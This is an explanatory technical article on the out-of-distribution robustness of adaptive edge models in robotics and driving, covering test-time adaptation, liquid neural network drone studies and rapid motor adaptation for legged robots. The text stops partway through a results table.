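# Out-of-distribution robustness of adaptive edge models in robotics and autonomous driving

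## What it means for a deployed model to adapt, and for its surroundings to be new

Much of the software on the onboard computers of robots and self-driving vehicles consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters, or weights, that engineers fit to example data. An edge model is a network that runs on the machine itself, within its limits of time, memory and power. Its weights normally stay fixed until the maker ships a new version. An adaptive edge model keeps adjusting while the machine operates, which is meant to help it cope with conditions absent from the training data. Engineers call such conditions out of distribution, or OOD, and the change between training and deployment a distribution shift.

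Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed precise definition of "out-of-distribution" (OOD) and that authors often leave it implicit. They add that a model can fail on a rare input from the same distribution as its training data, because a finite training set held too few similar examples. A failure therefore doesn't prove that the conditions were new, and an experiment on OOD robustness has to state what changed.

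### Fog, then ice

Suppose a carmaker trains a driving model on clear, dry days in one city and then sells the car somewhere colder.

Fog reduces the contrast and colour in camera images, but the correct response to the street stays the same. Statisticians call this change in appearance covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and correct answer, p(y|x), does not. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers on adaptation have studied this case more than any other. Fog does not always fit the definition, however. In dense fog, a pedestrian forty metres away may leave no trace in the image, so the correct answer no longer follows from the pixels as it did before, and no adjustment to the model can recover information that the camera never collected.

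If the road then freezes, the images may look much like those of any wet day, but the same steering angle and brake pressure now produce different motion. Even a camera network that handles fog perfectly does not help with this shift in dynamics. Sinha and colleagues would call it a concept shift, a change in the process that generates the data. Their example is a delivery drone whose actuators slowly degrade, making its learned model of its own motion dangerously inaccurate.

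The cold morning also brings a shift of situation, even if visibility is fine and the tyres grip. Drivers have abandoned cars across two lanes, people are walking in the road because the pavement is worse, and a police officer is waving traffic onto the wrong side. A mild version of this is label shift, in which the mix of things on the road changes while each of them looks the same, as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians. The harder version is a combination of familiar objects for which the training data held no example of the right action.

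In real conditions, these shifts usually occur together. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe that tasks, environments and bodies can change together, which makes it difficult to identify what needs adapting. One shift can also cause another. When a car slides half sideways on ice, its camera records a view of the road that no training drive contained. An experiment that adds artificial fog to recorded images tests a change in appearance, but not the effect of ice on the car's motion or the resulting change in viewpoint.

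### The networks, and one small layer inside them

Three families of network are common in this field. The first, the convolutional network, applies the same small filters at every position in an image. It stacks layers of these filters so that later layers can combine edges into larger shapes, such as wheels and then whole cars. It processes each image separately unless its designers add some form of memory.

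A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it updates its hidden state, a list of numbers, using the previous state and the new input. Liquid networks, which researchers have used to steer drones and cars, are recurrent networks.

A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as image patches, earlier frames or detected objects, and computes how strongly each piece should influence every other. These influences change with the input, although the weights used to compute them stay the same. Many driving models feed the output of a convolutional front end into transformer layers.

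Between the main layers of most such networks sit normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through within a steady range. Each one computes

output = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a group of values, and γ and β are a scale and a bias that the network learns in training. The variants differ in where μ and σ come from. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, takes them from batches of training images and stores running averages for later use. In fog the true averages move away from the stored ones, and every subsequent layer receives off-centre numbers. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, computes μ and σ afresh from the current input. It has no stored averages to go stale, though γ and β still date from training.

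These layers are attractive to adapt because they are tiny and sit throughout the network, so a small change in them affects everything downstream. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, change only the scales and biases. In UniAD, one of the driving models they adapt, these are 30,208 of about 132 million parameters.

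### What can change during use

The lightest form of adjustment changes no weights. A recurrent controller that receives a history of steering commands and resulting motion can settle into a different hidden state on ice than on dry asphalt, and therefore steer more gently. Or a separate module can estimate the road's friction and pass that estimate to the controller. Both are state adaptation, and a model that does only this is a fixed-weight model, however flexibly it behaves. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that new observations can update estimates of physical state, and so change the next action, without changing the parameters.

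Weight adaptation changes the model's parameters. A flight controller may adjust only a few coefficients that multiply a learned description of the wind. A camera network may recompute the stored averages in its normalisation layers, or adjust those layers' scales and biases. Other systems may update every weight. Niu and colleagues recommend updating the smallest set of parameters that can capture the expected shift, because updating all of them uses the most memory and lets a bad update do the most damage. Weight adaptation that relies only on unlabelled data arriving in deployment is called test-time adaptation (TTA).

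Niu and colleagues explicitly exclude ordinary hidden states from their definition of test-time learning, because these states change during normal operation without being driven by feedback. Some recent designs are harder to classify because they treat one matrix inside the network as "fast weights" and rewrite it during use, which makes it partly memory and partly parameter.

The distinction matters for safety, even if some cases are hard to classify. A fixed-weight model always computes the same function of its input history, so the tests engineers ran before release still apply, and clearing its hidden state returns it to a known starting point. Such a model can be unsafe too, since a wrong friction estimate can put a car in a ditch. After weight adaptation, however, the model no longer computes the function that engineers tested. Gao and colleagues' scheme for robots requires validation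 of new weights before release, but a car that updates its weights between two video frames has no time for that. The safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, has to cover whatever replaces this validation.

### An update with no right answers

Gradient-based weight adaptation repeats one step:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

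The loss measures how bad the model's output is. The gradient measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate scales the step. Fang and colleagues present this rule, restricted to normalisation parameters, as common to current test-time adaptation methods. In their description, the system takes a step for each new unlabelled sample and starts from the updated weights when the next one arrives.

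During training, the loss compares the output with a label, such as a box that a person drew around a pedestrian. These labels are not available in traffic, so the designer has to choose a loss that the car can compute from raw data and hope that it falls when the true error falls. The update rule does not guarantee this. A popular choice is to minimise entropy, which falls as predictions become more confident. Suppose there is a pedestrian ahead in fog, and the detector assigns a probability of 60% to a clear road and 40% to a pedestrian. A few updates can raise the probability of a clear road to 95%, which greatly reduces the loss but makes the prediction worse. Fang and colleagues use such a loss but pair it with a second signal because, as they acknowledge, confident perception can still be wrong.

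The substitutes that Niu and colleagues catalogue all have a weakness of this sort:

- A system can require matching predictions for several altered copies of one image, but the predictions may share the same mistake.
- It can reconstruct hidden parts of the image, a task that may have little to do with driving.
- It can treat the model's own predictions as labels, in which case early errors confirm themselves.

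Feedback is easier to get when the shift is in the dynamics. A controller that predicts how the car will move can compare the prediction with what the motion sensors measure a fraction of a second later. This gives it prompt feedback on the motion, but not on whether the manoeuvre was a good idea. Niu and colleagues similarly note that feedback from observed movement is frequent and needs no labels, but may not reflect success at the task. The easier feedback is probably one reason why some adaptive flight controllers come with mathematical guarantees while adaptive cameras generally do not.

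### Replayed drives and live ones

Researchers test driving models in open loop or closed loop, and the results do not mean the same thing. In an open-loop test, the model plans a path at each moment of a recorded drive, but its outputs do not move the car. The standard dataset is nuScenes, and the usual score is the L2 error, the average distance in metres between the model's planned positions and the human driver's actual positions over the next few seconds. In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs steer the vehicle, on a road or in a simulator such as Bench2Drive, and so determine what the camera records next.

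Replay is popular because it needs few resources and is repeatable, but it hides how small errors affect later plans. If a plan drifts twenty centimetres to the left, the next recorded frame puts the car back on the human driver's path. In a closed loop, the car stays twenty centimetres to the left and the next plan starts from there. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists other structural reasons why replay and closed-loop results disagree. Replay can count a good alternative route as an error, other road users do not react to the plan, and no controller executes it, so the effects of the controller's quirks are not tested. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also notes that a plan can lie close to the human path and still be hard for the controller to follow.

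*Where to Look* (2026) describes a model that has to reach a target viewpoint through a series of moves. Its choices matched the expert's at 72.1% of individual steps, but it succeeded in only 9.4% of episodes when it carried out its own moves, roughly thirty per episode. Its training had covered only the positions that an expert reaches, so it had never learned to recover from a mistake.

For driving, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores of the same models on open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven models, the rank correlation between L2 error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36. Models with smaller errors tended to drive better, as expected, but the correlation is far too weak to be significant with seven models. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, and the second-worst driving score. Hydra-NeXt drove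 best, with an error of 0.92 metres. The paper also recalls an earlier result that should worry anyone who relies on replay. A simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best open-loop scores on nuScenes.

The NAVSIM benchmark provides a better replay score. It checks a single four-second plan for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for progress, while the other vehicles follow their recorded tracks. Across eight models, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. But the model that ranked third on NAVSIM came fifth in the closed loop, where it was penalized for driving slowly out of caution. Eight models is a small sample, and the numbers come from several papers, so the correlation is encouraging but not settled.

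Adaptation adds another difficulty, because the model's own errors can enter the feedback it adapts to. The method of Fang and colleagues gets part of its feedback by comparing the car's observed motion with the model's earlier plan. In their nuScenes experiments, that motion was recorded from a competent human driver. On the road, it would come from the adapting car, including its recent mistakes. Fang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, but only on ten routes.

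### How much of the loss comes back

Papers on adaptation often report a recovery rate, the share of the lost performance that adaptation wins back:

recovery rate = (shifted error − adapted error) / (shifted error − clean error)

The clean error is the unadapted model's error in familiar conditions, the shifted error is the same model's error in new conditions, and the adapted error is its error in those new conditions after adaptation. A rate of 100% means a full return to clear-weather performance, and a negative rate means adaptation increased the error.

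The recovery rate does not show how large the remaining error is. For example, a hypothetical car strays 0.2 metres from the centre of its lane in clear weather, 4.2 metres in fog, and 1.2 metres in fog after adaptation. Adaptation removes 3.0 of the 4.0 metres of error that fog added, so the recovery rate is 75%. But a car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so this car still crosses the line. A second car of the same width strays 0.2 metres in clear weather, 0.4 metres in fog, and 0.35 metres in fog after adaptation. Its recovery rate is only 25%, but it is much safer to ride in, with or without adaptation, because it stays in its lane.

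In the fog tests of Fang and colleagues, adaptation recovered 79.9% of the accuracy that ST-P3, an older driving model, had lost. Its L2 error fell from 5.77 to 3.78 metres, but this was still more than three times the error of any of the other five models in the same fog without adaptation. CoIRL-AD recovered 91.1% of its lost accuracy, but its error fell only from 0.64 to 0.63 metres.

When the clean and shifted figures are close together, the recovery rate has a tiny denominator and can take almost any value. On Bench2Drive, where a higher score is better and the signs in the formula flip, one model gained 3.87 points for a recovery rate of 159.88%, while another gained 4.72 points for a rate of 11.25%. Such rates can also distort averages. Fang and colleagues report a mean L2 recovery of 36.4% across six models under heavy image noise, but one model has a rate of 94.8% because the noise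 added only about two centimetres of error. The other five average 24.7%. Recovery rates should therefore be reported with the three raw errors used to calculate them.

An adaptive model can be compared with the same model with adaptation switched off. A buyer or regulator also needs to know whether gains under artificial fog or in a replayed drive carry over to real weather and closed-loop operation, and whether the adaptive model outperforms fixed models, including one trained on broader data from the start. If both are true, they still need to know what evidence would show that it is safe to rely on a model whose weights, an hour into a journey, differ from those that were tested.

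## Drones and cars steered by liquid neural networks

Liquid neural networks are small recurrent networks whose hidden state follows a differential equation, a rule for how fast each number in the state changes at every moment. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues introduced them in *Liquid Time-Constant Networks* (2021). They are known mainly for a drone experiment in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (2023), in which Chahine, Hasani and colleagues trained six kinds of network on flights through woods and then tested them on the MIT campus. The liquid networks mostly flew best. They do not keep learning in flight, despite press coverage saying so, because the equation changes only their hidden state and their weights stay fixed after training.

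### A neuron that speeds up and slows down

In a liquid time-constant network, or LTC, each neuron's state x obeys

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I, t, θ)] x + f(x, I, t, θ) A

Here I is the input at time t, such as features from a camera image. The time constant τ is a fixed number of seconds, f is a small neural network with weights θ, and A is one more learned constant. The equation is easier to read after regrouping:

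dx/dt = −x/τ + f × (A − x)

The first term is a leak that pulls the state back towards zero over roughly τ seconds. The second pulls the state towards A, and f sets the strength of the pull. Hasani and colleagues loosely based this form on models of nerve cells, in which x is the cell's voltage and the second term is the current from its synapses.

Because f multiplies x, it also changes how quickly the neuron responds. The effective time constant is

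τ / (1 + τf)

which is the time the state needs to cover about 63% of the distance to its resting point if f holds steady. Suppose τ is 1 second. A weak input that gives f = 0.1 makes the effective time constant 1/1.1, or about 0.91 seconds. A strong input that gives f = 4 makes it 1/5, or 0.2 seconds. So a fifth of a second after the input arrives, the strongly driven neuron has covered 63% of the distance and the weakly driven one only about 20%. The resting point moves as well, from 0.09A to 0.8A. Between the two cases τ, A and θ have not changed at all. Only the value of f has, because f depends on the input.

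Hasani and colleagues prove that the effective time constant stays between τ and a lower bound that depends on the neuron's incoming connections. They also prove that the state stays within fixed limits however large the input grows, which prevents numerical instability but doesn't ensure that a drone turns the right way.

An LTC needs a numerical solver, which works through several small time steps for each new input. The closed-form continuous-time network, or CfC, replaces the solver with a formula that approximates the solution:

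x(t) = σ(−f t) × g + [1 − σ(−f t)] × h

In this version, f, g and h are three outputs of one shared network, t is the time since the previous input, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid sets the proportions in which g and h are blended. If frames arrive half a second apart, f = 4 gives a blend of 12% g and 88% h, while f = 0.1 gives 49% g and 51% h. As before, the input controls the pace of change and the trained weights stay fixed.

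Many of these networks also share a wiring plan. AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) describes how Lechner, Hasani and colleagues steered a car using 19 control neurons and 253 synapses to turn 32 image features into steering commands. Their design, called a neural circuit policy (NCP), has four sparsely connected layers modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. In the drone experiment, "NCP" means this wiring with LTC neurons, and "CfC" the same wiring with closed-form neurons.

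### The weights do not change in flight

In the algorithms that Hasani and colleagues published, training adjusts the network's parameters θ by gradient descent, while running the network updates only its state x. The equation contains no random term. Two press descriptions do not match these algorithms. Robohub contrasted liquid networks with networks that learn only in training, and wrote that "the liquid neural net's parameters can change over time". MIT News reproduces a line from Forbes that calls the weights "probabilistic rather than constant".

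A liquid network is a fixed-weight model with state adaptation. Chahine and colleagues write that LTC networks can "change their equations" in response to input. This describes the coefficient of the state x, which the network recomputes at every step, but the same state and input always produce the same coefficient. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent design since the 1990s, is also a fixed-weight model with state adaptation. It computes from each input how much of its memory to keep, so liquid networks were not the first to forget at a variable rate.

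Some of the same researchers treat learning during use as something engineers have to add. Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026), including two inventors of the LTC, Ramin Hasani and Daniela Rus, warn in *Online Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Controllers for Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* that fixed controllers degrade rapidly when the dynamics, the sensors or the task change. A closely related paper, *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026), describes a remedy in which a controller first learns to imitate human driving, and then a separate reinforcement-learning rule changes its parameters after each step. This improved driving in a simulated racing game and in a real line-following task. The method adapts the controller's weights during use, which the drones of 2023 did not do.

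### From the woods to a brick patio

Those drones had to find a red camping chair about 10 metres away and fly to it using only camera images. A run succeeded if the drone settled within 2 metres of the chair and kept it in the centre of the frame for 10 seconds. It failed if the chair left the view for good or if the drone had not arrived after 30 seconds.

To collect training data, a human pilot flew a quadcopter between five targets in the woods in summer, autumn and winter. Chahine and colleagues split the recorded flights into single approaches and trained each network to reproduce the pilot's velocity commands. They then fine-tuned each network only on approaches to one of the targets, a chair.

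They also altered the images heavily, shifting brightness by up to 40% of the maximum, scaling contrast and colour saturation by factors between 0.6 and 1.4, and adding random noise. More unusually, they made artificial flights from single photographs by moving and shrinking a crop window, so that the chair appeared to slide to the centre of the frame and grow. The matching steering command was the chair's horizontal distance from the centre, in pixels, times 0.01. These flights enlarged the training set more than 2.5 times and taught the networks almost directly to turn towards the chair. All six networks trained on them, so they cannot explain the differences between networks, but they probably account for a good part of the success.

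Each network received its images through a convolutional front end that reduced a frame to 128 numbers. The front ends had the same design, but each had its own weights because it was trained together with its network. Everything ran on an on-board NVIDIA Jetson TX2, a small computer with a graphics processor.

The network output a desired velocity, which the manufacturer's flight controller converted into rotor speeds, and a gimbal kept the camera level. Wind therefore affected the network mostly through small changes in the camera image. The experiment tests robustness to a shift in appearance, with very little shift in dynamics.

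The study compared the two liquid networks with an LSTM, two other continuous-time recurrent networks (GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN) and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies filters along the time axis. Each network steered 40 flights at each of four sites. Training Woods was the original site, and Alternative Woods was a nearby spot with a different background. Urban Lawn had buildings, windows and reflective metal. Urban Patio had brick paving and several other chairs as decoys, some of them red.

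| Network | Training Woods | Alternative Woods | Urban Lawn | Urban Patio | 95% interval, Urban Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | 16–43% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 9–32% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% | 14–40% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–9% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% | 37–67% |
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% | 52–80% |

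Chahine and colleagues give success rates without intervals. Those in the last column come from Wilson's formula for proportions, applied to 40 flights.

In the woods, the LSTM performed about as well as the liquid networks. On the patio, the CfC succeeded in 27 flights and the LSTM in 11, a difference of 40 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 57. Chance variation between flights probably doesn't explain a gap that large. The NCP's lead over the LSTM is 25 points, with an interval of about 4 to 43, so it is probably real but could be small. The 15-point difference between the two liquid networks could easily be due to chance.

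In a second test, back in the Training Woods, the drone started farther away than in any training flight. Each network flew the drone ten times from each distance.

| Starting distance | CfC (liquid) | NCP (liquid) | LSTM | ODE-RNN | GRU-ODE | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 70% | 5% |
| 20 m | 90% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 m | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

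At 20 metres, the CfC has a clear advantage even with only ten flights, because the confidence interval for nine successes (about 60–98%) does not overlap the one for no successes (about 0–28%). At 30 metres, the CfC's two successes are too few to distinguish it from the LSTM. The TCN's reported 5% must be an error, because ten flights can only give multiples of 10%.

The CfC also outperformed the LSTM when the researchers changed the task. It flew past three chairs in a row in 70% of runs (14 of 20), compared with 30% for the LSTM, and followed a moving chair for an average of 8.8 checkpoints, compared with 5.8. In the three-chair test, however, the drone registered a chair as reached when a large enough bright patch appeared in a map of the network's visual activity, so a network with untidy maps was at a disadvantage however well it flew.

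The networks ranked differently when the chair was half hidden behind a black curtain. The CfC's success rate on the lawn fell by about 30% and the LSTM's by about 60%, while the NCP's and the ODE-RNN's stayed at their usual levels, which was low for the ODE-RNN.

Chahine and colleagues also ran one test on recorded images, altering their brightness, contrast, saturation and noise. They measured how far the resulting commands would have moved the drone from the path it would have taken with the original images. The CfC deviated least, and the LSTM was among the steadiest of the other networks. Yet the LSTM lost the chair in most of its patio flights, a weakness that, as in other cases, appeared in closed-loop flight but not in replay.

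### "Exclusive to liquid networks"

In their abstract, Chahine and colleagues conclude that this level of robustness is "exclusive to liquid networks", in both the differential-equation version (NCP) and the closed-form version (CfC). Their own table contradicts this, because on the Urban Lawn the LSTM reached the chair in 25 of 40 flights and the NCP in 23. A difference of two flights is no evidence that the LSTM is better, but "exclusive" would be true only if the NCP were clearly ahead. The table supports only the narrower claim that the CfC was much better than the alternatives on both campus sites and the NCP was better on one of them.

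The study also compared few alternatives, and these included no transformer and no network whose front end had been pretrained on a large, general image collection. Chahine and colleagues argue that very large models need too much computing power to run on a drone's computer, which was reasonable for a Jetson TX2, but this rules out only large transformers. Researchers have since tried vision transformers on a related task, quadcopter obstacle avoidance, in 2025 work cited by *LNN-Fly* (2026), so a transformer comparison is no longer an unusual request.

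### The causal explanation

Chahine and colleagues argue that the differential equations in liquid networks help a drone ignore unfamiliar buildings because they let the network capture cause and effect. In their scheme, the task determines how the drone moves, and the movement determines what the camera sees. A network that captures these relationships flies the drone forward because the chair is ahead. Otherwise, it may rely on images of approaching trees, which went together with forward commands in the training flights but are missing on a patio.

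The mathematical part of the argument links LTCs to dynamic causal models, which neuroscientists devised to study how brain regions influence one another. In a simple dynamic causal model,

dx/dt = (A + I·B) x + C·I

the input I acts in two ways. Through C it pushes the state directly, and through B it alters how parts of the state affect each other. (This A is a matrix of connections, unrelated to the constant A in an LTC.) An LTC has the same double structure, because f both drives x and changes its rate of decay. Chahine and colleagues cite a proof by Vorbach, Hasani and others that an LTC reduces to a dynamic causal model as long as f is increasing, bounded and Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a limit to how steep it can be.

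Those conditions concern the form of the equation, so they would also hold for an LTC trained on randomly shuffled commands, which could have learned nothing true about chairs. The proof shows that the network can represent two kinds of influence, but whether it learns to rely on the chair or the trees depends on the training data. The proof applies to the LTC equation, which the NCP uses, but the network that did so well on the lawn was the CfC, which approximates that equation.

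The other support comes from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image a network responds to most strongly. Chahine and colleagues made theirs with VisualBackProp, which averages the activity in each convolutional layer into a map. It then works back from the last layer to the first, enlarging each map and multiplying it by the preceding layer's map. The liquid networks' maps highlighted the chair from the start of the flight, more clearly than the other networks' maps did.

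This is consistent with the causal explanation but does not establish it. VisualBackProp covers only the convolutional front end, and the liquid neurons come after it. Image augmentation greatly improved the maps of all the networks, so a clean map is not unique to liquid ones. In two cases that Chahine and colleagues illustrate, the LSTM's map highlighted the chair but the drone still flew away from it. They suggest a mismatch between the front end and the recurrent part, which is plausible. Such a mismatch would also mean that a map centred on the chair does not show that the chair controls the flight.

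Establishing a cause requires changing one thing while keeping the rest the same. The tests with the decoy chairs, the rotated chair and the curtain are modest experiments of this kind, and they are better evidence than the maps. Their results favour the CfC over the LSTM, though the CfC still missed the right chair on a third of its patio flights.

### From a rendered room to a real lawn

Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, widened the gap between training and use by training their networks entirely in simulation. The team took 430 pictures of an indoor flight room with a phone, reconstructed the room with Gaussian splatting, and coupled the reconstruction to a physics simulator. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as millions of soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs, and can draw it from any viewpoint.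 The drone had to approach a coloured target, hover, and turn left if the target was red or right if it was blue.

The liquid networks were CfCs with 34 neurons, and they were compared only with an LSTM. In the rendered room, the best liquid network succeeded on the first target in 96% of runs and the LSTM in 72%. In the real room, with 40 runs each, their success rates were 75% and 12.5%. On an outdoor campus lawn that was not in either network's training data, the liquid network succeeded in 20 of 40 runs (confidence interval about 35–65%) and the LSTM in none (about 0–9%).

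Architecture was not the only difference behind this large gap. The best liquid network had trained on images at irregular intervals, equivalent to 1 to 10 frames per second. Quach and colleagues say an LSTM cannot handle such irregular timing. A liquid network trained at a steady 3 frames per second, like the LSTM, is the closer match. It scored 55% in the real room, but Quach and colleagues did not test it on the lawn. The LSTM also had about 25 times as many parameters. A smaller LSTM might have overfitted the simulated room less, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the liquid network's advantage comes from its dynamics and how much from its small size. The LSTM had already failed in the real version of its training room, so its score of zero on the lawn adds little evidence about how it handles new scenery.

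Liquid networks can fail at this task too. In a simpler simulator, Quach and colleagues had each network follow a trail of 100 targets at 3 frames per second. The liquid network trained at that rate averaged 83.4 targets, and the one trained at irregular intervals averaged 56.1. A third, trained at 9 frames per second, averaged 2.3, hardly better than the LSTM's 1.4. Although the CfC formula explicitly includes elapsed time, the third network had been trained on only one value of it and failed when tested on another.

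The three liquid networks had the same design and learned from the same flight paths. They differed only in the timing of their training images, yet their scores ranged from 2.3 to 83.4. Training details can therefore matter as much as the choice of architecture. In 2023, Chahine and colleagues flew one final model for each architecture, so the confidence intervals for their patio flights account for variation between flights but not between training runs.

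Quach and colleagues write that large changes of scene can severely reduce performance and that engineers will still need to vary the simulated scenery during training, a step they deliberately left out.

### Small tracks, full-size roads and outside checks

The work on cars is at an earlier stage. For *Depth Matters*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2025) drove a small-scale car with a physical steering wheel to collect training data for lightweight recurrent controllers. They found that adding depth measurements to colour images markedly improved the predicted steering commands.

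A sequel by Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Domain-Shift Generalization of Liquid Neural Networks in Autonomous Driving*, tests distribution shift directly. They trained liquid and gated recurrent networks (the family that includes the LSTM) on indoor driving with a small car, then tested them without further training in an outdoor, full-scale driving environment. The liquid networks transferred much better, while the gated ones often could not finish a drive without a large deviation or a crash. The workshop paper's abstract gives no success rates or number of drives, and does not specify whether the full-scale environment was a real road or a simulator. The study therefore supports the direction of the drone results, but the abstract does not show how large the effect is.

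These studies are not independent of one another. Hasani and Rus co-wrote the original LTC paper, the 2020 work on neural circuit policies, both drone studies and the 2026 driving study. Radu Grosu, another inventor of the LTC, worked on all of these except the drone studies. Chahine and colleagues also declare a provisional patent filing on part of their work. None of this is improper, and inventors are usually the first to test what they invent, but the same group has mostly chosen the tasks and tuned the competing networks.

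Other researchers have mostly examined different problems. *Optimizing liquid neural networks* (2024) compares LTCs and CfCs with an LSTM on an Atari game, solar forecasting and steering-angle prediction, and stresses how much the choice of training settings matters. Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, study pattern recognition and clinical use. LNN-Fly concerns drones, but it addresses mismatched timing rather than the unfamiliar scenery of the patio flights.

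The review *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) calls OOD generalization a key advantage of liquid networks, but it surveys published results and does not test this claim itself. It includes one comparison in which a plain liquid network did worse than a neural ODE, an older kind of continuous-time network. In predicting the path of a damped sine wave, the liquid network had a loss of 2.55 and the neural ODE had 1.99. A modified liquid network did better than both, with a loss of 1.07. This task is much simpler than steering a drone, but the result shows that a liquid network does not always outperform similar models.

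None of this work repeats the experiment in which networks trained on flights in the woods were tested on a campus. Chahine and colleagues have published their code and training data, so another laboratory could train ten CfCs and ten LSTMs of equal size, plus a small transformer, and test whether each can fly a drone to a chair on a different patio.

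## Legged and off-road robots on unfamiliar ground

A walking robot on unfamiliar ground has to control its legs on a surface that may slip, sink or tilt, and choose a route by judging ground it has not yet stepped on. Researchers have mostly used state adaptation for leg control. In Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), a four-legged robot estimates the conditions underfoot from its recent motion while its weights stay fixed. Weight adaptation is more common for choosing a route. In *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2023), as the robot walks, a small network relearns which ground is passable.

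Both approaches compete with a simpler idea, which is to train a fixed model on such varied conditions that it needs no adjustment.

### One gait for every surface

Most learned walking controllers begin training in a simulator, where falls do no damage. No simulator matches the real robot exactly, so engineers vary the simulator's physical settings at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) names Tan and colleagues (2018) among the first to use it for walking robots. They varied the robot's mass, its friction with the ground, the strength of its motors and the delay in its control signals. According to the review, the method assumes that a controller that handles sufficiently diverse training environments is more likely to work in an unfamiliar real one.

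The drawback is that a controller with no way of telling ice from grass needs one gait that is tolerable on both. Kumar and colleagues complain that this makes it too conservative. For some sets of conditions, no compromise exists at all. Take a toy system in which an imbalance x grows by half at each step unless the controller corrects it:

next x = 1.5x + b × u

Here u is the correction, and b is +1 or −1 depending on the surface. When b is +1, the fixed rule u = −kx shrinks the imbalance only if k is between 0.5 and 2.5. When b is −1, k must be between −2.5 and −0.5, so no single k works for both values of b. A controller that remembers its first correction and the result can work out b and then use a suitable k.

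*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers sets of linear systems where no single memoryless linear controller can stabilise every system, but a single linear controller that uses a short history can.

It is slightly misleading to present randomisation and adaptation as alternatives, because adaptive walking controllers also train on randomised conditions. They can only learto recognise conditions that vary during training. Unlike plain robust controllers, they have enough memory to identify the current conditions.

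### Half a second of motion

Kumar and colleagues worked with the Unitree A1, a relatively cheap robot dog that weighs about 12 kg. Their controller used 30 measurements from the robot's body and no camera. The measurements were the positions and velocities of 12 joints, the roll and pitch of the torso, and whether each foot touched the ground.

They trained it in two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the controller had privileged information, meaning facts about its surroundings that a real robot could not know. These were 17 numbers covering the payload's mass and position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the local height of the terrain. An encoder network μ compressed these 17 numbers, e, into eight, which Kumar and colleagues call the extrinsics, z. The base policy π, the network that chooses the robot's actions, then received z along with the current sensor readings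 x and its own previous action:

z = μ(e)

action = π(x, previous action, z)

The policy output a target angle for each of the 12 joints. The encoder and the policy were trained together by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn more reward. The reward favoured forward motion up to 0.35 metres per second and penalised wasted effort, jerky movement, slipping feet and hard footfalls. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

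On a real hillside, nobody can supply the 17 numbers. The second phase therefore trained an adaptation module φ to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which span half a second:

estimated z = φ(last 50 states and actions)

This can work because a joint rarely moves exactly as commanded, and the error depends on the load, the friction and the motors. The simulator provides the true z, so the module can learn by supervised training to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the true value.

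Kumar and colleagues collected the module's training data by letting the robot walk with the module's own estimates of z, which were initially random, and pairing the resulting stumbles with the true z. If the policy had walked with perfect knowledge of z, the module would have seen only smooth walking. The view-seeking model in *Where to Look*, which had trained only on an expert's positions, was not trained on its own errors in this way. The second phase took another 80 million steps and three hours.

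On the robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and the adaptation module 10 times a second. The two are not synchronised, so the policy uses the module's latest estimate. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that took the whole history directly, but it produced an unnatural gait in simulation and could run only 10 times a second on the A1's computer. Neither the policy nor the module changes its weights after training, so RMA is a fixed-weight model with state adaptation, like the liquid networks. Controllers that adapt to slopes and slip with a stability guarantee usually adjust coefficients instead.

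### What the estimate adds

In simulation, Kumar and colleagues trained each method three times and tested every resulting policy over 1,000 episodes. They changed the conditions at random during each episode, on average once every 100 steps, or about once a second.

| Method | Information about conditions | Success | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | True extrinsics from the simulator | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
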